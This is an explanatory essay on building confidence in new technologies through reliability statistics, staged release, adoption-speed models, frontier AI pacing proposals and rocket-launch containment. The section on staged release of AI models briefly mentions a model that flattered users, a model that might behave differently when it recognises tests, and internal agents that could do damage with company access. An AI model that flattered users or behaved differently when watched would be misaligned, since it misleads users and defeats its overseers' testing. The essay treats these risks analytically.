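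Concorde, the supersonic airliner, differed greatly from its predecessors because its speed required a new wing shape, special alloys, unusual landing gear and a higher cruising altitude. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 aircraft entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. Boeing 737s made about 232 million in the same period. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence of a crash rate, because an aircraft with a true rate of one crash in 2 million flights could have had the same record through bad luck. Either way, 50,000 flights were too few to show that Concorde was as safe as regulators had assumed.

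Downer argues that the aviation industry learned how to make one family of designs reliable but did not discover a general method. Anyone who wants to make a fundamentally different machine equally reliable has to start almost from the beginning. He thinks nuclear engineers cannot make reactors reliable in the same way, because reactors are too few and too varied to build up a comparable operating record.

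Airliner designers also learned from dozens of crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people and left others to investigate. No society could accept that many accidents if a single one could devastate a region. The builders of such a technology can still keep their designs stable and study near misses, but they will lack most of the kind of evidence that made airliners safe.

### From past uses to the next ones

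Developers need to know whether a product is likely to be safe in the next stage of testing or release, and even a limited record of earlier results can help them judge that. They seldom need to prove that it will be safe for its whole life before anyone uses it.

Suppose that testers know nothing about p beforehand and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting assumption a uniform prior. After r uses without a failure, the chance that the next n uses will also be free of failure is

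∫(1 − p)^(r+n) dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)^r dp = (r + 1)/(r + n + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With r = 1,000, the chance is 91% for the next 100 uses but only 50% for the next 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result for continuous running: without prior knowledge, a period free of failure gives even odds of another period as long.

Developers usually know something beforehand. They may have checked a simple design thoroughly, or built similar ones that never failed. Suppose this makes them 90% sure that the design has no dangerous fault, and they spread the remaining 10% evenly over all values of p. After 1,000 safe uses, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 falls from 50% to about 1 in 18,000.

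That figure is far too optimistic because the uniform prior puts nearly all of the 10% doubt on faults that would show up often, and 1,000 uses would have exposed almost any of those. The most worrying fault is one that appears about once in 1,400 uses, since it would go undetected through 1,000 uses about half the time. If the whole 10% is on faults of that kind, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses is about 2.6%, hundreds of times higher.

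Conservative Bayesian inference always assumes this worst case. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as "90% sure that there is no fault", and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits them. The table compares the approaches after 1,000 uses without a failure.

| Number of further uses | Chance of a failure: uniform prior | 90% sure of no fault, doubt spread evenly | 90% sure of no fault, worst case |
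|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 100 | 9% | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 270 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 38 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 14 |

In the last column the risk never exceeds 10%, however many uses follow, because a design without a fault never fails.

The number of test miles RAND calculated also depends on how confident the developer is before testing. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a developer aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If it is 90% sure beforehand that it has succeeded, it needs only 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million. The developer that is 90% sure starts with odds of 9 to 1 and has to roughly double them to reach 19 to 1, which is 95%. The one that is 10% sure starts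 at 1 to 9 and has to multiply its odds by 171, but this takes only about seven times as many miles because the odds grow exponentially with the miles driven without a death.

Strigini (2025) gives an example in which engineers claim a failure probability of one in 10 million and are 90% sure of the claim. If the probability is one in 100 when the claim is wrong, the overall probability is about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. The result therefore depends heavily on the engineers' confidence in their claim, which somebody has to justify. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments works the same way.

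Testing can be futile even when every test succeeds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that one use of the software has no effect on the next. An assessor who is not confident enough in the software at the start can then become less confident after a long run of successes, because the run may mean that successes tend to come in streaks, which would make each one weaker evidence of reliability.

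### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turn the worst-case calculation into a plan for releasing a product. A developer begins with enough confidence for a small amount of use. If that goes well, it justifies a larger amount, which can in turn justify more. They call this confidence bootstrapping. The product's confidence horizon at each point is the amount of further use that keeps the risk of an accident below a chosen limit.

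The horizon is a fixed multiple of the safe use so far. The table shows how strong a developer's prior belief in a faultless design must be for different multiples.

| Horizon as a multiple of past use | To be 90% sure of no accident | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If a developer expands a release by a small step, it can start with a prior belief much weaker than the confidence it ends up with. For a hundredfold step, the two are almost equal, so the developer is relying much more on what it believed before the release than on the record.

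Suppose that a developer of self-driving cars is 80% sure that its cars have no dangerous fault, or only faults so rare that they hardly matter in early use. If it accepts a 10% risk of an accident, it can extend testing by about three times the accident-free driving so far. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine, for a total of 13 car-months. If there has been no accident, the developer can justify another 39 car-months, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

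A growing fleet has a shorter horizon. With a multiple of 5, a year of safe operation justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size, but only about a year and a half if new vehicles enter service at a steady rate. Bishop and colleagues also consider five vehicles that run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month. The horizon drops to about ten months when production starts. If the factory adds only three a month in the first year, the horizon never drops below about 15 months, which leaves more time to notice a problem.

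Unlike in the ruin formula, a 10% risk at every step need not end in an accident if the design may be faultless, because a growing safe record makes it more likely that it has no faults. If a developer is justifiably 80% sure that its cars have no dangerous design fault, the total risk from such faults cannot exceed 20%, however many steps follow. If it is instead 80% sure that any faults are very rare, the risk from those rare faults adds up with use, so 20% is only a rough limit for the early period.

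Regulators may already be doing something like this with aircraft software. Aircraft of one type may together make 100 million to a billion flights, but flight tests before certification may provide only about 1,000. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) hypothesize that the tests are still sufficient because regulators at first need to be confident only about a few aircraft over perhaps six months. Six safe months then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet. They proposed asking certifiers whether this hypothesis was plausible.

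In this method, a single accident destroys all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early use. If engineers expect less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and one happens in the first 100,000, they have good reason to be alarmed. But a large fleet of cars will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, so the method suits only the fleet's early period. A vehicle that does one simple job in a mine or factory might never have an accident, so the method could cover its whole life.

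Peter Bishop argues that developers can justify stronger claims about safety if they also consider what happens after a failure. Safeguards outside the software may prevent the failure from causing an accident, and programmers correct the fault once they detect it.

### Reusing evidence after a change

The calculations so far have assumed that neither the product nor its surroundings change. When developers change something, they often either treat the old record as fully valid or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes an approach between these two.

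In one example, a self-driving car has run safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now run there in spring and summer. Bad weather and darkness will be rarer, so an assessor is 90% sure that the car will fail no more often than before. The assessor is also 80% sure, for each of the two periods, that the car fails in fewer than one traffic scenario in 10,000. After 200 safe scenarios in spring and summer, the assessor can be about 84% confident that the failure rate in those seasons is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from autumn and winter raises this to about 90%. Those 1,000 old scenarios can replace only about 120 new ones, and adding more old ones makes little difference.

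The 2026 paper covers changes of setting and leaves changes to the car itself for later work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) had already applied similar mathematics to new versions of a car. The assessor again has to justify the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. That can be difficult because a software repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a system.

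### Running a staged release

Before starting a staged release, a developer has to decide how many people or machines will get the technology first, how long to wait, what to monitor and what result to require before moving to the next stage.

The first group of users should be small enough that the developer could accept harm to everyone in it, but a group that small will probably miss rare failures. If a failure affects one user in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95% among 3,000 users (the rule of three) but only 26% among 300. Releases therefore need several stages, each with more users than the last.

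The developer can also make each failure less harmful in the early stages. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* gives the example of Wilbur and Orville Wright. Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, had died after losing control of a glider, and the brothers decided that control was the main problem. They experimented with gliders for years before adding a motor. They sometimes flew a glider from the ground like a kite, and when they flew in one they stayed low, over soft sand. Wilbur reasoned that once they had mastered control, a motor failure would mean a slow descent and a safe landing.

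Samuel Langley had a head start on the Wright brothers and more money, but he put power ahead of control. He launched a powered aircraft hoping the pilot could steer it once airborne, and his last attempt ended in the Potomac River. The Wrights practiced on gliders first, which let them survive long enough to learn. This is only one case, and their method did not make flying safe. Orville later crashed during a demonstration and killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge.

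The waiting time matters because people continue to receive a product until somebody notices that it is harmful. If a failure harms nearly everyone it reaches, then

number harmed ≈ rate of release × delay in detection

If it harms only some of them, the developer multiplies the result by that share.

In a London drug trial in March 2006, doctors gave humans TGN1412, an antibody intended for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, for the first time. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys. Six healthy men received it, about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes of their doses, all six had a violent immune reaction, and within a day they were critically ill, though all survived. The first symptoms took about an hour to appear, and by then the doctors had dosed all six men. If they had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have harmed only one man. European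 guidelines have since called for trial sponsors to give a new drug to one person first and observe the effects before dosing others.

The same arithmetic applies to software, where the numbers are much larger. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had received it and crashed. If the company had first sent the file to one computer in a hundred and waited just as long, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent files of this kind, which help the program recognise new attacks, to everyone at once. Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to restart many of them by hand. The company then promised to release such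 files in stages too.

The records a developer keeps during the wait also affect the conclusion. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that should intervene when a self-driving car is about to do something dangerous. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without recording which kind occurred, assessors may become far too confident in the software, even when they try to interpret the log cautiously.

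Before the results arrive, the developer should also write down the rule for continuing the release, because once they do, customers will be waiting and a delay will cost money. The rule can be a confidence horizon, or a list of events, any of which stops the release until someone has explained it.

### Where staged release fails

Early X-ray workers did not know that the rays were dangerous. They calibrated their machines with their bare hands, and many later had to have their hands amputated. When harm takes years to appear, a release that looks gradual may reach a whole population before the first victim falls ill. Waiting a month between stages would not reveal such harm. Developers would have to wait years or find an early sign of the damage, such as a change in the blood.

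Early users may also differ from later ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter, and note that a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. The first people to receive a new drug are often healthy young volunteers, whereas the eventual patients may be old and take several other medicines. Similarly, in the months before its July crash, CrowdStrike had sent out several files of the same type without trouble, but none had made the program read the piece of data that caused the crash.

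Some failures occur only when a technology is widely used. Ten self-driving cars in a city mostly meet human drivers, but a hundred thousand would mostly meet one another, and a shared fault could block every main road at once. Criminals also have more reason to study a program with a hundred million users than one with a few hundred. A small trial can run perfectly without revealing anything about such failures, so later stages need their own checks, and the developer has to be able to reverse a release even after it is complete.

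### Staged release of AI models

Developers of frontier AI usually widen access to a new model in steps. Their own staff use it first, then outside testers and selected customers, then the public. Some functions, such as help finding security flaws in software, may remain limited to approved users even after the public release. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between.

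A model that runs on the developer's own computers suits staged release because the developer can limit the number of users, observe how they use it and restore the previous version within hours. But publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a single, irreversible step because anyone can copy them.

Even when a release can be reversed, the developer needs measures that will reveal its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small share of users had tried it and liked it. Most people enjoy flattery, so users' approval was a poor measure of this fault.

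Having many users helps developers find failures. If a model handles 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 33 million conversations has a 95% chance of occurring at least once on any given day. Somebody still has to recognise the failure, and subtly bad advice may go unnoticed.

Confidence bootstrapping is harder to apply to these models than to a vehicle in a mine. The worst-case calculation requires a justified belief that the system has no dangerous faults, or almost none, and no developer can justify that belief for a large AI model. Developers also replace their models so often that each one has a short record, and they have no accepted way to show that a new model is no worse than the old one. Users who try to misuse a model search for its failures, so past conversations are not a random sample of future ones. A model that recognises tests could also behave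 differently in general use.

The first stage of a release may not be the safest. Few people are at risk while only the developer's testers use a new drug or car. But an AI developer's staff may use a new model as an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, and give it access to the company's code and computers. The agent could do serious damage before any customer has seen the model, so developers need to apply their checks before internal use as well as public release.

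## How fast to scale up while the risks are still being learned

A developer who releases a technology in stages must still decide how large to make each stage and how soon to start the next. The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they see the harms, "control has become costly and slow", because firms, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

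Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. Correction is cheaper with many small units than with a few large ones, and with low fixed costs than with high ones. He saw long lead times, heavy investment and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling object that he never said how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people should gain influence over it.

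Later experience has been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that new machines often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators who understand air pollution can predict much of what a new kind of factory will emit. Even when regulators act late, they may catch up, as they did with car exhaust after millions of dirty cars were on the road. But catching up works only if the damage builds slowly and can be reversed. AI fits all three of the article's descriptions of where trouble is most likely: harms that arise in new ways, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and technologies with broad, loosely defined capabilities.

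### An example over two periods

Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A period of full use yields a benefit worth 10 if the technology is safe and does harm worth 300 if it is dangerous. Use at a smaller scale brings proportionally less benefit or harm. The example lasts two periods, and society stops using the technology once it discovers a danger.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
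|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully at once | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 300 | 4 |
| Wait one period, if time alone reveals the danger | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Wait one period, if only use reveals the danger | no adoption | 0 |
| Try it at one tenth of full scale, if the trial reveals the danger | 0.95 × (1 + 10) − 0.05 × 30 | 8.95 |

Waiting is the best policy if society learns about the danger by waiting, for instance through research done in the meantime. Society then gives up one period's benefit and avoids all the harm. If society can learn only by doing, that is, by using the technology, it knows no more after waiting than before. Full use in the one remaining period would have an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so a society that waits never adopts the technology. In this case, a small trial gains almost as much as waiting does when society can learn by waiting.

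The trial does so well because the example assumes that it always reveals a danger. If it might miss one, and society goes ahead with full use whenever the trial looks safe, the trial's value falls by 0.15 for every percentage point in the chance of a miss. The trial is still better than immediate full adoption if it has at least a two in three chance of revealing the danger. A trial on a tenth of the population will easily meet that threshold for common harms, but not for a harm that takes twenty years to appear.

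### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which people learn about a new technology's risks by waiting. Every sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. But a disaster may happen, in which the new technology turns out to have harmful uses and some sectors that have switched to it cannot go back. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely ever to happen.

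A sector should switch once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The loss includes all later damage and the output the old technology would have produced. As μ falls, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage.

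In their example, the two economists start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters too. They assume that any disaster arrives after 20 years on average, that half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and that the yearly damage in those sectors is one to five times what they produce. The new technology starts level with the old one, which improves by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two rates of improvement for the new technology.

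| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Share of sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

Adoption should be gradual and speed up only once a disaster has become unlikely. Surprisingly, the last two columns show that the faster-growing technology should be adopted a little earlier in the first few sectors but more slowly after that. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power, so harm grows faster in a sector that can't abandon a faster-growing technology. The other is that most of the benefits of rapid growth lie far in the future, so a few years' delay hardly reduces them.

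Companies left to themselves would move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so a harmful use might come first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a separate tax for each sector or, if governments know too little to set one, a temporary ban on using the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

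The result depends on the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economists acknowledge that early use might teach people more or increase the danger. They also leave out rules that prevent misuse, and such rules could justify faster adoption. The figure of 40 to 60 years is not a reliable forecast, because nobody has measured the quantities used to calculate it.

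### If only use reveals it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reverses the assumption about learning. In his model, society can discover a danger only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the level of use as a share of full scale. A trial at one tenth of full scale would miss nine dangers in ten. The table applies these assumptions to the two-period example and shows how widely society should use the technology in the first period, depending on the chance that it is dangerous. In the irreversible case, society can expand its use later but cannot reduce it.

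| Chance of danger | If society cannot learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | full use | full use | full use |
| 2% | full use | full use | 82% |
| 3% | full use | full use | 54% |
| 3.5% | none | full use | 46% |
| 5% | none | full use | none |
| 7% | none | none | none |

If society can reverse its decision, learning by doing favours earlier adoption. Without a chance to learn, the technology is worth using only if the probability of danger is below about 3.2%. The prospect of learning raises that limit to about 6.3%, because society risks one bad period and can use what it learns in the next.

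The effect of irreversible use is more complicated because it depends on how pessimistic society is. A society that would otherwise have adopted the technology fully should hold back part of it, in case evidence of danger emerges. A slightly more pessimistic society, which would otherwise have refused the technology, should use some of it to learn whether it is dangerous. At a 5% chance of danger, what society would learn isn't worth the risk, and it should not use the technology at all.

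Large first steps do well in Gans's model because he assumes that learning is proportional to use. The earlier calculations for staged release suggest that this assumption undervalues small trials when a failure is common, because a few thousand users will probably reveal it and millions more would add little information. The assumption fits better where harm appears only at scale, as in Gans's example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes how people behave once everyone uses it. Laboratory research can easily miss such effects.

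Gans also leaves out failures that society does not survive. The harm in the first period may be large, but people are always alive in the second to apply what they learned.

### A speed limit for a company that knows more than its regulator

In both models a single decision-maker weighs all the benefits and harms. In practice a company usually decides how fast to go, knows more than its regulator and bears only part of the harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) add these problems to a model in which people learn both by doing and by waiting. They assume that nobody can reduce the use of the technology once it has grown, and ask which policy would leave society best off in the worst case when the regulator does not know what the company may find out or how much the company cares about harm.

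The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology, and the company can choose any level below it without paying a tax. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it made the decision using only its own information. It then revises the limit as it learns more.

In the two-period example, suppose that use is irreversible, so a dangerous technology does harm in both periods, and that the company counts only a tenth of the harm. It would adopt the technology fully at once, with an expected value to society of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 600 = −11. Limiting use to one tenth in the first period, and raising the limit only if the trial looks safe, increases the expected value to 7.45. If the company's own research would reveal any danger before the first period, even this company would not use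 a dangerous technology, and the expected value rises to 10.45. A company that is keener than society to expand will go slower than the limit only when it has good reason, so its private knowledge can only help.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy offers a better guarantee than the adaptive limit. Several others offer an equally good one, but the regulator may later have reason to abandon them. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only time-consistent policy that offers the best guarantee. Time-consistency matters because a company that expects the rules to change may hurry or stall to influence them.

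Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, which considered only learning by doing. They warned of "weak optimism", in which a company becomes slightly more confident each time it sees no disaster, enough to continue but not enough to justify continuing from society's point of view. With a tax alone, this can go on until the harm is enormous, but a fixed upper limit prevents that.

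The theory does not give a value for the limit. A regulator needs its own estimate of the danger, a way to measure the level of the technology, and enough power to enforce the limit. The model has only one company and one regulator, so it leaves out foreign rivals that would keep scaling up. It also focuses on the worst case, so a limit based on it can hold back a technology that later proves safe.

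People can also use time to make the technology less dangerous, for example by developing a vaccine or passing a law, though the benefit depends on the work they do in that time. The main model leaves out this use of time, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as long as this happens no faster when the technology is more widely used.

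### The cost of delay

Delay also does harm when the new technology would replace something dangerous, as Wildavsky argued. In a 2016 speech quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, asked how many people might die while the country waited for perfect self-driving cars. The year before, 35,200 people had died on American roads.

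*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the model covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast they improve and how fast people adopt them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the report as finding that the early policy saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

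Little of that gain comes from the first cars. If cars that are 10% safer did 1% of all driving, they would prevent about 35 of 35,200 deaths a year. The early policy saves more lives mainly because cars on the road improve and spread sooner, so the argument relies on learning by doing.

It also assumes that somebody can tell when the cars have become 10% safer. A fleet would have to drive roughly 25 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was 10% below the American rate of 2013. A regulator would have to rely on less serious crashes, which are more frequent, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

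The record since then is better than the early policy required. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel by January 2025. Its researchers compared these miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to between one and two deaths over that distance, so even 127 million miles was too few to compare deaths usefully.

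Problems still appeared as the service grew. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Federal regulators investigated both problems. Waymo's cars are still safer than human drivers on average, but both problems show why the checks between stages are needed even when the average is good.

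Waymo's record supports part of each side's case. If its cars are as safe as they appear, some people who died in ordinary cars would have lived if the service had spread faster. But Waymo passed the 75% mark for serious injuries with a few thousand cars at most, so it did not need to sell a merely adequate car nationwide to learn. The comparison with human drivers also covers only the cities and conditions where Waymo chose to operate.

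Driverless cars are well suited to early deployment because a crash harms only a few people, engineers can correct the software of every car, and a city can take a fleet off its streets. Delaying an AI model that might help to cure diseases also does real harm, but a mistake with such a model may be much larger and harder to reverse.

### Pacing frontier AI in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until people no longer understood or controlled the results. They said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

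In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation and described some steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks that people can build it safely.

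Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A few weeks earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before,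 largely with the help of AI.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement.

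The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the six-week training delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so much of the progress toward more capable models does too.

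A waiting period has a larger effect if a company applies it to every new model, because the delays add up. The table gives the group's median estimates and those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
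|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock say that researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. They note that Amodei wrote in his September essay about the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two", and that his proposed waiting period would gain less than that. All these figures come from a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

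Critics wanted far more. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he wrote that the new measures would slow the car to about 85, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland and his colleagues favour a pause and an international agreement because they think making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

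The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive and doesn't account for how much safer they might be by then. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though it barely changes the arrival date. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, this is time spent making the technology less dangerous. Outsiders can judge it only by the security and alignment work that Anthropic completes.

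The waiting period is closer to a speed limit, because it restricts how quickly each advance can contribute to the next. But a company adopted it voluntarily, called it an experiment and can end it if a rival pulls ahead. In the theory, a regulator sets the adaptive limit using its own information, and the limit applies whether or not the company agrees. Amodei's proposed law would come closer to that, but it would not bind developers in China, who he estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind in most cases.

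## Containment by distance and barriers

Staged release and speed limits give engineers time to find a technology's failures before many people use it. Containment works even if engineers miss those failures, because its designers assume that a failure will happen and put distance or a barrier between it and the people it could hurt. Rocket launches are a good example because American regulators treat containment as a calculation.

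New rockets often fail. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, requires a company to show that a failure is unlikely to hurt the public, but not that a new rocket will work.

### The casualty calculation

The licensing rules are in Part 450 of Title 14 of the federal regulations. According to eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the government's online edition, the expected number of casualties among the public must not exceed 1 in 10,000 per launch. A casualty is a death or a serious injury. In its simplest form the calculation is

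expected casualties = chance of failure × casualty area × people per square kilometre

The casualty area is the total area in which falling debris would kill or seriously injure anyone standing there. Suppose a rocket has a 10% chance of failing, its debris has a casualty area of 0.001 square kilometres, and it flies over land with 10 people per square kilometre. The expected number of casualties is 0.1 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.001, ten times the limit of 0.0001. Moving the route over land with 0.1 people per square kilometre reduces this number to 0.00001, a tenth of the limit.

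The rocket is no more reliable than before. To meet the limit on the original route, engineers would have to cut the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, which could take many flights.

A real analysis divides the flight into short periods and adds up the risk from each, because the debris and the people below change along the route. It covers toxic gas and blast waves as well as debris. Until 2016 the FAA allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of the three hazards. That year, a new rule replaced the separate limits with the present combined limit, partly because the calculations were too uncertain to justify the old precision.

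Until a new rocket has flown twice, a company estimating its reliability must take into account how earlier rockets developed in similar circumstances performed. The estimate for a new company's first rocket therefore reflects the poor record of other companies' first rockets. After two flights, the company must use the rocket's own record, including anomalies.

Two more limits address serious dangers that an average can obscure. No member of the public may face a risk above one in a million per launch, so a company cannot concentrate the risk on a few people. The company must also estimate the expected casualties from each foreseeable failure, assuming that the failure happens. If any estimate exceeds 0.001, the company needs a system that can end the flight, or a flight record good enough to satisfy the FAA. On the original route in the example, the figure is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so even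 a rocket with a tiny chance of failure would need one or the other.

The limit applies to each launch, so total risk still grows with the number of launches. AVweb's *FAA Seeks Input on ‘Priority Airspace’ for Space Launches* mentions a projection of 10,000 American launches a year by 2035. If every launch were exactly at the limit, 200 launches a year would lead to one expected casualty every 50 years, and 10,000 would lead to one every year. Reentries from orbit have a separate limit of the same size.

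### Hazard areas and flight termination

Before a launch, the company works out the areas of land, sea and airspace that debris could reach, and the authorities keep people out of the most dangerous parts. This is enough for a small rocket that lacks the energy to carry anything beyond the cleared area, a method Part 450 calls physical containment. A rocket bound for orbit has enough energy to reach another continent, so it usually carries a flight safety system as well. As the FAA defines it, such a system may break up the vehicle or stop it without destroying it, for instance by cutting off its engines.

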